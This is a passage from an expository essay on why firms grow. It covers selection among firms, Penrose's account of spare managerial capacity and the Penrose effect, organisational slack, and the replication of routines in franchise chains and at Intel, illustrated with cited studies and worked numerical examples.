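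The reserves matter more to the question of power than the theorem about maximisers does. The steady payer above adds an average of £200,000 a year to its capital, without limit, and cash is about as close as a firm can get to a resource that is useful for any purpose. Dutta and Radner allow their non-maximisers to have goals of their own, whereas Nelson and Winter's firms just have rules. But the calculation would be the same for a finance director who paid the usual dividend every year because his predecessor had. Takeovers could limit this growth, since a large pile of cash attracts bids. The model leaves them out, but Dutta and Radner expect that costly takeovers would restrain hoarding but not end it. If competitors could copy the best firm instantly and without limit, only maximisers would find funding.

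Competition among a few large firms can favour expansion more directly. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may improve its chances relative to its rivals by giving up some profit, if this hurts them more. Overproduction can have this effect. Suppose two firms make pumps with no running costs, and the price of a pump is £120 minus £1 for every pump they make in total. If each makes 40, the price is £40 and each earns £1,600, and neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If one makes 50 instead, the price falls to £30, and that firm earns £1,500 while its rival earns £1,200. The firm that expanded earns less than before but more than its rival, so if growth depends on relative profit, its habit of overproducing will spread.

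### How strong is selection in practice?

All these models depend on profitable or productive firms growing faster than others, but in real industries the link is weak. In a 2007 study, the economist Alex Coad found that French manufacturers' profits had so little effect on their later growth that he thought it might be better to treat the two as independent. Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues studied French and Italian manufacturing in 2010 and found large, lasting differences in productivity between firms in the same industry, but the more productive firms did not grow much faster.

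Other researchers ask how much of an industry's progress comes from selection at all. Average productivity is $\bar A = \sum_i s_i A_i$, and its change over a period has three parts:

$$\Delta \bar A = \sum_i s_i\,\Delta A_i + \sum_i (A_i - \bar A)\,\Delta s_i + \sum_i \Delta s_i\,\Delta A_i .$$

Growth in an industry's average productivity can be divided into three parts. The first is improvement within firms, and the second is the shift of market share towards firms that were already more productive. The third is the combination of the two, which is positive when the firms that gain share are also the ones that improve. Suppose two pump makers with equal market shares produce 50 and 60 pumps per crew. Ten years later, both have improved by 10 per cent, and the more productive one has 60 per cent of the market. The average, weighted by market share, has risen from 55 to 61.6. Of that gain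 of 6.6 pumps, 5.5 come from improvement within the firms, 1.0 from the shift in shares and 0.1 from the combination.

In a 2015 study of manufacturers in the United States and Europe, Dosi and colleagues found that improvement within firms contributed much more to productivity growth than the movement of market share between them. They also found that a firm's growth was more closely related to recent changes in its productivity than to how productive it was compared with its competitors. These findings fit poorly with a simple replicator equation, in which more productive firms steadily gain market share, and better with the idea that firms grow when they have learned something.

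Such comparisons can miss selection that works by closing firms or outlets. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth of labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from new, more productive shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. But many of these openings and closures took place within the same companies, so managers were often choosing which shops to open and close. Selection among continuing firms may also be hard to see because many other things affect growth. *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) addresses this measurement problem.

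A weak link between profit and growth counts against Friedman, but it does not by itself refute the idea that growth routines spread. A rule that makes firms hire eagerly will cover more and more of an industry, even if those firms are no more productive than the rest, as long as they keep growing faster and do not go bankrupt. It therefore matters more whether firms' growth rates persist. Coad found, again among French manufacturers, that small firms which had grown fast one year tended to do worse the next, while growth in larger firms was more likely to continue. The pattern for small firms is closer to the coin toss than to steady growth of 5 per cent a year for 50 years. If small firms do have stable growth routines, luck mostly hides their effect.

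Selection is slow when a routine adds only a little to growth. Suppose a hiring rule adds 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth instead of three, so that the two equal firms grow at 2.3 and 2 per cent. After 50 years their shares are about 54 and 46 per cent, and it takes nearly 500 years to reach 81 and 19. Few firms or markets stay recognisable for anywhere near that long. Competition is then a poor explanation of why a particular firm became large, and most of the explanation lies in what happens inside it, whether that is a standing rule, a manager's ambition or something the staff learned.

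Routines can also spread much faster than the firms that invented them can grow, because other firms copy them. Alchian expected managers who cannot work out the best policy to imitate whatever visibly successful firms have in common, such as a conventional mark-up or the usual advertising budget. A pump maker might adopt the eight-week hiring rule because the largest firm in the trade uses it. He wants profits and may not particularly want a bigger firm, but the rule will make his firm grow if orders keep coming in. The largest firm may also have succeeded by luck, in which case the rule will spread through the trade without having helped any firm.

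## Why do spare managers and equipment make firms grow?

Once its backlog has gone, the pump firm has about 40 people to spare, and its hiring rule doesn't cover what to do with them. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that managers in this position would look for other work for the 40 to do, and that much business growth starts this way. Her argument concerns what happens inside a single firm, so it could hold even where competition does little to favour one firm over another.

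Penrose describes a firm as a bundle of resources under one administration, including machines, buildings, welders and managers. Each resource can yield many services. A welder can weld housings, train apprentices or mend customers' old pumps for the same wage. Kor and Mahoney (2004), in *Edith Penrose's (1959) Contributions to the Resource-based View of Strategic Management*, stress that two firms with the same resources will usually get different services from them. Managers seldom know everything their resources could do, and they keep thinking, in Penrose's words, "there ought to be some way in which I can use that" (quoted in Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007, *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*).

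### Why some services always go unused

One reason firms have spare capacity is that resources come in whole units. Suppose one machine makes 40 pumps a day and another packs 60. A firm that sells 40 a day needs one of each, and the packing machine is idle for a third of the day. At 80 a day it needs two of each, and a third of the packing capacity is still idle. Both kinds of machine are fully used only at 120 pumps a day, with three making and two packing, or at a multiple of that output. If the firm also needs a machine that tests 50 pumps a day, the smallest output that leaves nothing idle is 600. With dozens of kinds of machine and specialist, a firm will practically never reach a size at which everything is fully used.

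The other reason is that people get quicker at their work. When the pump firm hired its third crew, the production manager had to work out new shifts, find space for the benches and settle who would train whom. For the fourth crew, he could reuse most of those answers. In Penrose's theory, the time he saved becomes a resource the firm has not yet used. *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007) treats this learning as central to Penrose's account, because it means that a firm creates spare capacity by carrying on its business, even if nobody wants a larger firm.

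Firms are tempted to use spare services because they cost almost nothing extra. Suppose each of the 40 people costs the pump firm £600 a week, or £24,000 in total. A repair service could employ them all and bring in £10,000 a week after paying for parts. If the firm had to hire people for the repair service, it would lose £14,000 a week. If it uses people who are already on the payroll and have nothing to do, it is £10,000 a week better off.

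This reasoning holds only while the firm has to pay them anyway. If it could dismiss all 40 without cost, it would save £24,000 a week and be better off than if it expanded. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to expand when they have spare resources they cannot easily shed, such as a third of a packing machine or a manager's free afternoons. Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte (2012), in *Managerial services and complexity in a firm's expansion process*, note that firms can dispose of spare resources, but that many are partly specific to the firm and so are more valuable when used there.

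Each round of expansion leaves the firm with new spare capacity. The repair service needs a van but uses it only three days a week, so somebody soon asks what it could carry on the other two. After a year, the repair staff have learned the common faults and finish the week's work by Thursday. This is why Penrose thought the inducement to expand was always present.

### How managers limit the speed of growth

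Pitelis objects that calling spare services nearly free ignores the time managers spend putting them to use, and that this time can be expensive. Penrose herself treats that time as the main limit on growth. Someone has to plan the repair service, find customers and fit it in with the rest of the firm, and the people who could do this are mostly busy running the existing business.

The limit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let $M$ be the hours that experienced managers supply, $R$ the hours that the present business takes, and $c$ the hours needed for each 1 per cent of growth. The fastest the firm can grow, in per cent a year, is

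$$g_{\max} = \frac{M - R}{c} .$$

In a made-up example, a firm's managers supply 100 hours a week. Running the present business takes 80 of those hours, and each 1 per cent of growth takes 4, so the firm can grow by at most 5 per cent. A year later the firm is 5 per cent larger, and each further 1 per cent of growth takes 4.2 hours. But the managers have turned much of last year's new work into routine, so running the larger business takes only 76 hours. That leaves 24 hours for growth, which raises the limit to about 5.7 per cent (24 divided by 4.2).

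The firm's growth limit depends on how much the managers learn. If the larger business had taken 5 per cent more of their time than the smaller one, they would have spent 84 hours on it instead of 76, and the second year's limit would have been 3.8 per cent. To keep growing at 5 per cent, the firm needs to get those hours down to 79. Penrose similarly argued that growth can speed up only if the managerial services available for expansion increase faster than the services that each dollar of expansion requires.

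A firm can get round this limit by hiring more managers, but only slowly. Penrose thought that a management team consists of people who have learned to work together, and that a newcomer can't get this experience by buying it or reading about it. In a phrase that Kor and Mahoney quote, "experience itself can never be transmitted". The existing managers have to train the new ones, which takes up some of the same 20 spare hours they need for expansion.

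A firm that exceeds the limit grows more slowly afterwards. Suppose the managers in the illustration push for 8 per cent growth in the first year. That takes 32 hours a week when they have only 20 to spare, so 12 hours of ordinary work go undone. The next year, the business is 8 per cent larger, and its ordinary work takes 86.4 hours because nobody has had time to make the new work routine. Clearing up the neglected work takes another 12. That leaves 1.6 hours, enough for growth of about 0.4 per cent. After two years the firm is 8.4 per cent larger than when it began, compared with 11 per cent if it had stayed within the limit.

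Fast growth in one period uses up managers' time and so slows growth in the next. Economists call this the Penrose effect. It limits how fast a firm can grow, but Penrose saw no limit to how large a firm could become. A firm growing at a steady 5 per cent a year doubles in size in about 14 years without straining its managers.

### Can slack keep the peace instead?

Richard Cyert and James March, whose book came out four years after Penrose's, saw a different use for spare resources, or slack, which was to make conflict within an organisation bearable. They saw an organisation as a coalition of groups whose interests conflict, and no contract or pay scheme removes the conflict entirely. With 40 spare people, the pump firm's sales staff can promise rush orders and the foremen can give older workers lighter shifts, without anyone reopening the argument about when to hire. The firm could use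 all 40 people this way without selling any more pumps.

Cyert and March had expected people in organisations to search for new methods when something went wrong, which implied that struggling firms would innovate more than successful ones. The studies available at the time did not support this, so Cyert and March added that slack can also lead to change. Firms with slack can fund projects that some group in the firm badly wants but that managers would refuse when money is short.

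Pitelis thinks this explains where the money comes from better than it explains why anyone would spend it on something new. The group with the strongest support might prefer to spend it on a nicer canteen. In Penrose's theory, managers have a reason to innovate, since they want profit and have nearly free resources to pursue it with. But she leaves out conflict within the firm. She considered only firms that grow successfully, and these must already have found some way to handle it.

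Both accounts can fit the same company. Pitelis cites Penrose's 1960 study of the Hercules Powder Company, an American maker of explosives. Demand for explosives fell after the Second World War, so its managers had a problem to solve. But the company had also developed skill in organic chemistry that was useful in other businesses, and it diversified into them. It is hard to say how much of the move came from the problem and how much from the spare skill.

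Pitelis suggests that how a firm uses its slack depends on its internal relations, its competition and the opportunities it sees. Where groups inside the firm broadly share a purpose and competition is fierce, he expects slack to go into innovation. Where those groups are hostile to each other and competition is weak, managers will more likely use it to placate them. A firm that does well now but sees few openings ahead may spend it on defending its market power, which would increase or at least preserve that power but bring little growth. He supports this with company examples but admits that spare resources, conflict and perceived opportunity are all difficult to measure.

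### Do short-handed firms really slow down?

Tests of the Penrose effect usually compare the same firms over two successive periods. *The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) did this for Japanese companies that had invested in the United States. Companies that sent more managers from Japan, and those with longer experience at home before entering the American market, were better able to keep growing from one period to the next. Penrose would predict this, since both kinds of company could more easily produce capable managers for the new operation.

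Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte followed 91 large German companies between 1985 and 2007. They counted 5,848 expansion steps, in which a company founded or acquired a subsidiary and held at least half its shares. For each company, they measured what happened to its management board in one three-year period and how fast it added subsidiaries in the next. They compared each company with itself at other times, so lasting differences between companies could not explain the result.

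A typical company in the sample added about 17 subsidiaries in three years for every 100 it already had. The coefficients refer to the logarithm of that rate, so they translate into percentage changes:

| Change in the first period | Coefficient | Effect on the expansion rate in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| Board members have on average served together a year longer | 0.082 | about 8.5% higher |
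| Board grows by a fifth, for example from five members to six | 0.177 for a doubling | about 3.6% higher |
| One step into a wholly unrelated industry (4 points) | −0.018 a point | about 7% lower |
| One more unit of cultural distance from existing markets | −0.047 | about 4.6% lower |

All four effects were statistically significant and in the direction Penrose would expect, but modest. An extra year of shared experience raises the typical rate from about 17 to 19 subsidiaries per 100. Adding the four measures increased the share of the variation the model explained from 20.0 to 23.4 per cent. The study measures managers' time only indirectly, through the size and shared experience of the board. A company that already plans to expand may appoint more directors first, in which case the plan would explain both the larger board and the later growth.

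In the German data, companies that had taken many expansion steps in the first period expanded more slowly in the second, but this effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant once Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte accounted for how unfamiliar the new industries and countries were. Expanding in familiar ways seems to put little strain on managers, so a firm that repeats the same kind of expansion can keep expanding for longer than one that has to work out each step afresh. Franchise chains can open so many similar outlets for the same reason.

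Lockett and colleagues tested the effect on a much larger group of 6,433 Swedish firms that grew between 1987 and 1996. They separated organic growth, in which a firm adds staff and sales itself, from growth by buying other firms. Earlier organic growth held back later organic growth, as Penrose predicted, but acquisitions may have encouraged it. An acquired firm comes with its own managers, who can share the work, and with knowledge that may help the buyer find new lines of business.

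But managers' lack of time is only one explanation for a slowdown. Lockett and colleagues think a more important one is that firms use up the opportunities close to what they already do. A pump maker, for example, first sells to nearby towns and later has to look for customers it understands less well. They also cite the economist Paul Geroski, who argued that if hiring and training managers were as costly as Penrose supposed, the effect on firms' growth rates should be easier to see. Luck would also produce some of the same pattern. A firm that grew fast because of one exceptional order will probably grow more slowly the next year, however many capable managers it has.

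The make-up of the management team seems to matter too. Chen, Kang and Butler (2018), in *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?*, studied listed manufacturers in Taiwan and found that the Penrose effect was more likely where top managers had similar education, professional backgrounds and length of service. This may be because similar managers are good at the same tasks and leave the same ones undone. The result is in slight tension with the German finding that long service together helps, although a team can be both varied and well acquainted.

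### Do firms with spare money grow more?

The studies of management teams test the brake in Penrose's theory, but testing the inducement requires seeing whether firms with more slack grow more. Bradley, Wiklund and Shepherd (2011), in *Swinging a Double-Edged Sword*, used accounts and questionnaires from 1,076 Swedish firms with 10 to 249 employees. They measured slack as a firm's working capital, including cash, stock and unpaid bills owed to it, minus what it needed to pay its own bills, and then looked at how much its sales grew in later years.

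Firms with more slack grew more (unstandardised coefficient 0.597). A firm with one standard deviation more slack had sales growth about 0.86 standard deviations higher, which is a very strong association. Adding slack to the model raised the share of variation explained from under 4 per cent to almost 49 per cent.

The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain. Bradley and colleagues measured growth in money rather than as a percentage, and large firms tend to have both more spare cash and bigger changes in sales. They controlled for firm size, but the standard deviation of slack was about 21 times its average, so a few firms with enormous surpluses or shortfalls could account for much of the association. An analysis that limited the influence of extreme cases gave similar results for statistical significance, which supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

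Bradley and colleagues also expected slack to make managers comfortable enough to stop looking for opportunities. Their questionnaire measured six aspects of an enterprising style of management. Firms with more slack scored lower on five of them, including desire to grow and openness to new ideas. Higher scores on three of those five went with faster growth. So slack helps growth directly but also harms it by making managers complacent.

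However, this harm is tiny. Multiplying the coefficients along the three paths that were significant at both ends gives a loss of about 0.004, against a direct gain of 0.599. Firms with high slack also put more emphasis on selling to new customers abroad and less on recombining what they had to improve their products, so spare money appears to help firms do more of what they already do.

Hutzschenreuter and Horstkotte also included financial slack as a control variable and found no significant effect. The two studies are hard to compare, because the German companies were large and publicly traded, so they could probably raise money for a good project even without spare cash. The researchers also measured growth by counting new subsidiaries instead of sales. Spare cash may decide whether a smaller firm expands, while a large firm is more likely to run short of managers who can carry out the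 expansion than of money.

### Who decides to use what is spare?

In Penrose's theory, spare capacity arises without anyone planning it, from the sizes in which machines are sold and from the way people learn their jobs. Managers then choose carefully what to do with it. As Kor and Mahoney show, Penrose counted a new activity as successful only if it turned out to be a better use of the firm's resources than any alternative, and she expected managers to keep reviewing all their activities by that standard. These managers are optimising directly, and they want profitable growth, unlike managers who expand the firm at its owners' expense.

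Habit still affects which options managers consider. Penrose held that managers respond to their own image of the market, and that working with particular resources shapes this image. A production manager with 40 idle pump builders will think of repairing pumps long before he thinks of opening a bakery. Lockett and colleagues add that managers tend to search close to what they know and that their routines narrow the search further. Managers can therefore choose an expansion deliberately, but from options limited by their experience.

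The combination is more persistent than the hiring rule. If a new tax makes the repair service unprofitable, Penrose's manager closes it, but he still has 40 people to pay and will look for another use for them. He would stop if the spare people left, whereas an owner who wanted size for its own sake would hire replacements. While they remain, he may look like such an owner from outside, because he responds to each obstacle by trying another route.

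Whether such growth brings power depends on what is spare. Experienced managers and cash are useful for almost anything, while pump builders who can only build pumps give the owner few new choices. Penrose expected firms to keep profit beyond what shareholders needed as dividends, to pay for further growth. She didn't think profit was the only motive. According to Pitelis, she preferred a broader explanation that included power and "the mere love of the game". Her theory allows for a wish for power but does not require one.

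Managers also don't always act on the inducement. Lockett and colleagues began with 8,562 Swedish firms that had existed throughout their ten-year study period, and 2,129 of them, about a quarter, had not grown. By Penrose's reasoning, all of these firms had unused services, but they may have lacked customers or capable managers, or their owners may have been content with their size. Lockett and colleagues left them out of the analysis because Penrose had meant her theory only for firms capable of growing. The theory can explain how firms with willing managers expand, but it can't be used to estimate how many firms have such managers.

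## How do firms and franchises grow by copying routines?

A restaurant chain opening its five-hundredth branch has much less to work out than the pump firm finding work for 40 spare people, because the chain can copy its 499 earlier branches. Management scholars call this replication, in which a firm sets up many similar outlets that copy one way of doing business. Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski, in *Replication as Strategy* (2001), noted that companies in over 60 industries were growing this way. They thought other scholars had dismissed replication as the use of a simple formula, and so had overlooked how a firm finds a formula worth using.

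Winter and Szulanski's theory has two phases. In the exploration phase, the firm tries out products, locations and procedures until it has a business model that works. In the second phase, it stops changing the model and copies it on a large scale. They expected a firm to need a long period of learning before it started copying, and thought that copying too fast could do lasting damage.

*Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, by Aman Asija, Dimo Ringov, John Joseph and Szulanski, describes an American franchise chain that followed this pattern closely. The chain began in 1980 and spent several years working out which routines every outlet should follow. It settled them in the second half of the decade, then opened 2,444 outlets between 1991 and 2000 without changing those routines.

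### What exactly is worth copying?

A template is a working example, often an existing branch, that a firm copies when it sets up a new outlet. Foss (2009), in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core*, notes that a firm may also work from a more abstract description of its locations, procedures and products.

The template always includes things that don't matter. A successful photocopying shop may have long opening hours, a wide counter, a cheerful owner and a university across the road. Winter and Szulanski call the part worth copying the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Foss describes the core as the full and correct specification of the features that a firm can copy and the places where they will work. For the photocopying shop, it might include the long hours and the nearby university but not the counter. Friesl and Larty (2010), in *Replication of Routines and Capabilities*, add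 that someone who knew the core would also know how each feature affects results and which local conditions help or harm it.

No firm knows all this, partly because staff can't fully explain their own skills and partly because there are so many possible causes. Suppose the shop has 20 features that the owner could keep or drop. If each affected sales separately, she could open 20 trial shops, each lacking one feature, and compare them. But the effect of one feature may depend on another, as when long hours help only where there are students about at night. She would then have 1,048,576 combinations to consider, and luck would affect the sales of every trial shop. So the firm can only learn about the core gradually, by opening outlets and watching how they do.

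Friesl and Larty cite a mathematical analysis by Jan Rivkin, who found that in a complex business even a slight deviation can spoil the whole copy. If a format depends on getting 30 steps right, a new owner with a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right has only a 21 per cent chance of getting them all right. At 99 per cent per step, her chance rises to 74 per cent.

### Why is knowledge cheap to reuse but hard to copy?

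The pump firm could use its hiring rule at ten factories at once without taking anything away from the first, whereas its lathe can work in only one factory at a time and wears out. Economists call a resource like the hiring rule non-rival. In *Replication*, Bengtsson and Lindkvist describe replication as a search for a resource "of Arrow's type", one that a firm can use repeatedly without loss of value.

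Suppose a chain spends $F$ on finding a good format and $k$ on passing it on to each new outlet. With $n$ outlets, the average cost per outlet is

$$\frac{F}{n} + k .$$

If $F$ is £3 million and $k$ is £40,000, the cost per outlet is £340,000 for a chain of ten and £43,000 for a chain of a thousand. Once the chain has spent the £3 million, each further outlet has to earn back only £40,000. The format therefore gives the chain a reason to expand, as Penrose's half-used packing machine does, but unlike the machine, it can serve any number of outlets without reaching capacity.

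The £40,000 is there because a way of running a shop can't simply be copied like a computer program or a trained AI model. In the chain that Asija and colleagues studied, new owners trained for two weeks, half of it hands-on work at a training outlet. Regional managers also helped choose sites and train the owners. A district manager at Hardee's, a hamburger chain, estimated that opening one restaurant took more than half her time for several weeks. Franchising reduces the demand on managers' time because each new shop comes with an owner to run it.

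Copying within one firm is easier than copying between firms. Grandinetti (2022), in *A Routine-Based Theory of Routine Replication*, notes that a chain has a template to consult and specialists who plan each new outlet, while an employee who leaves to start a rival business has only his memory. Copying within a firm also concentrates power more. When pump makers imitate each other's hiring rule, many separate firms grow, but when a chain copies its own shops, every new shop pays fees to the same headquarters and buys from suppliers that headquarters has chosen.

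### Copying things that nobody can explain

Intel has copied more thoroughly than most companies. It develops each new way of making chips in a development plant, then transfers it to its factories. McDonald reports in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* that few things varied in early transfers, so engineers could easily trace a problem to its cause. This became harder with the one-micron generation of chips. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) blames uncontrolled innovation by engineers for limiting output in that generation.

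Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel copied nearly everything between factories, including production steps, equipment, suppliers, plumbing, clean rooms and training methods (Intel, 1998). In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a transcript from a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, Craig Barrett, who later became chief executive, recalls introducing the policy at a meeting of 21 people. When someone asked whether they could vote on it, he said yes, but that he had 22 votes. Even the paint and tiles are the same in all the factories, and Barrett admits that the ban on local adjustments drives many of his staff "nuts".

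One new Intel factory even had a door that led nowhere, because the door in the original factory had led to another building, Szulanski told INSEAD Knowledge in *Knowledge transfer*. Intel's engineers could surely have worked out that they didn't need the door, but if they were allowed to decide which doors matter, they would soon be deciding which pipes matter, and they are more likely to be wrong about pipes. If an unnecessary part costs £2,000 and leaving out a necessary one would cost £10 million, copying the part is worthwhile whenever the chance that it matters is above 1 in 5,000.

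Gasser, who worked for Intel, reports that the method raised output in the next three generations of chips he examined. He compared them with earlier generations, which differed in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from copying.

An exact copy also makes it easier to find out what went wrong. Szulanski describes a German chemical company that built a plant in Thailand and ran into trouble. Because the company had copied its German processes exactly, its staff could rule out changes they had made themselves, and they soon traced the problem to the local water. If they had altered ten processes to suit Thailand, they would have had ten more possible causes to check.

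Rank Xerox, the European arm of the photocopier company, provides a test of whether having a template, or working example, helps a firm transfer its practices. *Template use and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (Jensen and Szulanski, 2007) follows the company over eight years, through three successive attempts to transfer practices across 15 countries. The first and third attempts worked and the second failed. Szulanski says top managers supported all three equally but had no working example to show people in the second. A general decline at Xerox can't explain the failure, because results recovered when the template returned. But there were only three attempts, and staff may have been less willing to go along with the second for other reasons. Szulanski mentions employees who feign enthusiasm for a new practice until management loses interest.

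### A plan for growth in 335 steps

Mail Boxes Etc., an American chain offering postal and business services, expanded abroad by selling master licences. A master licensee buys the right to build a network of franchises in a country and recruits the shop owners. The company gave its licensees a 52-week plan with 335 steps for building the network. This plan was a stored routine for expansion, like the pump firm's hiring rule but much longer.

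Szulanski and Jensen (2008) measured how closely licensees in 23 countries followed the franchise plan and how their networks grew afterwards in *Growing through copying*. *When innovation hurts*, a BYU News article from the university where Jensen taught, gives the main figures. Licensees who followed 33 more steps, about a tenth of the plan, had 20 more stores after eight years. The average licensee followed about half the steps, and one who followed all of them would have had 163 more stores than the average licensee. After eight years the advantage faded, and adapting to the local market became more important.

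These figures imply that the later steps in the plan added more stores than the earlier ones. Going from half the plan to all of it means about 167 more steps, or five lots of 33. At 20 stores per lot, that would add about 100 stores, not 163. Both figures would fit a network of about 81 stores that grows by a quarter with each further tenth of the plan, which would make sense if the steps support each other. But if few licensees came close to completing the plan, the figure of 163 is mostly an extrapolation.

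The experiences of two licensees may help explain the averages. The licensee for Austria thought his market was too different from the American one for the plan to work unchanged, so he looked for better-educated shop owners who could innovate. These owners expected a higher return on their money, which his changes didn't produce. Fewer people wanted to buy franchises, and the network grew more slowly. The Canadian licensee also thought the American model was not ideal for his country, but he copied it exactly for four years before changing anything. His network became the second largest in the company.

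The study gives moderately good evidence that copying helped networks grow. Szulanski and Jensen compared copying in a network's first year with growth in later years, so the later growth can't have caused the copying. But a well-funded and energetic licensee would probably complete more of the plan's steps and also sell more franchises, regardless of how good the plan was. The plan may also have been easier to follow in countries that resembled the United States, where the shops would have done well anyway. These explanations are hard to separate with only 23 countries. Szulanski and Jensen write only that exact copying "seems to enhance growth".

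### Do outlets fail because they deviate?

In *Reproducing Knowledge* (2012), Winter, Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen followed nearly 2,500 American outlets of a chain selling business services, office supplies and photocopying. All of the outlets opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 closed in that time, after an average of 3.4 years. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* summarises an earlier version of the study.

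Headquarters recommended 12 standard products and the share of sales each should bring in, from 36 per cent for the most important to 2 per cent for the least. The researchers measured how far each outlet's sales departed from this mix. An outlet one standard deviation further from it was about twice as likely to fail. The researchers separately measured the share of sales from products not on the list, and an increase of one standard deviation in that share also doubled the risk.

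Even a doubled risk of failure would be low, because only about 4.4 per cent of outlets failed during the study. Twice that rate is about 9 per cent, so more than nine in ten of the deviating outlets would still be open.

Owners may also deviate because their shops are already struggling. An owner whose photocopying business is collapsing might start selling greeting cards to pay the rent. If the shop then closes, the cards will look like a cause of failure in the data when they were a symptom. The researchers took account of each outlet's size, earlier growth, changes of ownership and nearby competitors, which should remove part of this problem but not all of it. An owner may see trouble coming before it shows in the sales figures, and a poor manager may both ignore the list and run the shop badly.

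Asija and colleagues dealt better with differences between owners. In their main analysis, they compared each outlet with itself from month to month, so a lasting difference in ability couldn't explain the results. They also estimated that outlets lacking at least one of 13 required products had 5.53 per cent lower sales. But an outlet earns nothing from a product it doesn't offer, and the average product would account for 7.7 per cent of sales. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that leaving out one product harms the rest of the business.

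The survival and sales figures do not show which outlets were most profitable, because the researchers studying survival had no data on costs. A shop that sticks to the list may last longer but earn less for its owner than a riskier shop with its own mix. The franchisor gets part of its income from royalties on sales, so it could still prefer the first shop.

### How much local adaptation helps?

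Jensen's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Replication of Organizational Routines* (2006), complicates the case for exact copying. He found that moderate adaptation went with better performance, though adapting early or late in an outlet's life was harmful. The Canadian licensee's four years of copying fit the finding about early adaptation. The finding about late adaptation is harder to reconcile with the Mail Boxes Etc. study, in which local needs became more important after eight years. But that study concerns a national network, which may age differently from an individual shop.

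One argument for adaptation is that owners know their own area. In *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience* (2004), Kalnins and Mayer found that pizza restaurants in Texas were more likely to survive if their owners already had experience nearby, but experience gained further away didn't help. Friesl and Larty also cite Cox and Mason, who found that differences between local markets made it hard for franchises to standardise everything. Franchisors tended to allow changes as long as these didn't affect the core of the business. The chain that Asija and colleagues studied similarly made some routines optional for owners.

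Szulanski agrees that firms eventually have to adapt, but he advises them to copy first and make changes later, when managers can compare the copy with the original. Starbucks began in Seattle by imitating Italian coffee bars, with opera music, no seats and no skimmed milk, then dropped whatever Americans disliked. Changing a practice too early may also make it harder to transfer. Jensen and Szulanski (2004), in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices in Cross-Border Knowledge Transfers*, examined 122 transfers within companies and found that transfers were more difficult when people had adapted the practice. However, people may have adapted those practices because the transfers were already difficult.

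Foss and Anna Jonsson found that IKEA explores and copies at the same time instead of in sequence. It encourages employees to question proven solutions and has units whose job is to spread what they learn. In Foss's view, IKEA is tracking an Arrow core that keeps changing. If customers' tastes change quickly enough, a firm that fixes its template for ten years will end up opening outdated shops, however accurately it copies the template.

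Mail Boxes Etc. seems to have relaxed its approach too. Its *Why become a Master Licensee* tells prospective licensees that they will adapt the business to local conditions. The company grew from 700 outlets in 2001 to 1,600 in 2019, an average of about 4.7 per cent a year. That growth is respectable, but it doesn't show whether licensees who adapted more did better.

The evidence in favour of copying also comes mainly from businesses that already had a good template. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Factors for New Franchise Success*, which draws on a study of 157 companies in 27 industries, reports that three-quarters of new franchise systems fail within twelve years. Copying one of those systems exactly would have reproduced a failing business. The two large American studies of outlets also cover the same trade, and apparently the same chain. Copying the template closely is good advice for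 a new owner in a proven chain that sells photocopying and parcel services, but much less certain advice for a firm whose model is untested or whose customers keep changing.

### Does fast growth spoil the copies?

A chain has to check its existing shops while it opens new ones, and the same people often do both. In the chain that Asija and colleagues studied, 72 regional franchisees each oversaw an area with an average of 41 outlets. They found new owners, helped them open, and then visited to check whether they were following the required routines. The researchers expected quick expansion to draw attention away from these visits.

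They found the expected effect, which was statistically significant but small. When a regional franchisee opened ten more outlets in a month, each existing outlet lacked on average 0.05 more required products, or one more for every 20 outlets. Few regions ever opened ten in a month. The effect was weaker where regional franchisees had seen outlets fail after neglecting the routines, and where the pace of openings had varied. These franchisees may have learned to open new outlets while maintaining the routines at existing ones.

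Headquarters had limited means of enforcing its rules. The franchise contract made all 13 products compulsory, but suing owners seldom worked. The most serious threat was refusing to renew the contract when it expired after ten years. The average outlet lacked about one required product in a given month. A chain therefore has less power over its shops than a map of its outlets might suggest, and that power depends on people who visit the shops and notice what is missing.

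### Who decides, and who only follows the steps?

Someone in a franchise chain usually wants it to expand. Master licensees pay for the right to build a network. The regional franchisees in the American chain received part of each new owner's initial fee and later royalties, so they had good reason to find more owners. Headquarters can also optimise directly by comparing countries, estimating the returns and deciding which to enter.

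The steps are amortized, so owners can follow them without knowing why they work, and often nobody could tell them. Jensen says of the Mail Boxes Etc. plan that "nobody knows for sure which of those 335 steps are important". At Intel, even the man with 22 votes asked his engineers to copy things whose effects he couldn't fully explain.

The pump firm follows a rule about whether to expand, whereas in a franchise chain people make that decision and the stored steps determine only how the chain expands. If a government put a heavy tax on opening new shops, headquarters could stop selling franchises within days, while the owners of existing shops carried on offering the standard products. So a chain's growth should respond to incentives faster than the pump firm's, even though its shops change slowly. People's decisions and stored steps are not completely separate, because a licensee working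 through the plan also follows stored instructions for recruiting the next shop owner. But she bought the licence to have a network, and can stop recruiting if it no longer pays.

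## Do company managers pursue size for its own sake?

A franchise owner who decides against opening an unprofitable shop keeps the money she saves. The chief executive of a large company who makes a similar decision keeps very little of the saving, because other people own most of the company. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large American companies in which 90 per cent of chief executives owned less than 5 per cent of the firm. Suppose one of them owns 1 per cent and spends £10 million of the company's money on a factory worth £6 million. The owners together lose £4 million, but his share of the loss is £40,000, and he may value running a bigger company at more than that.

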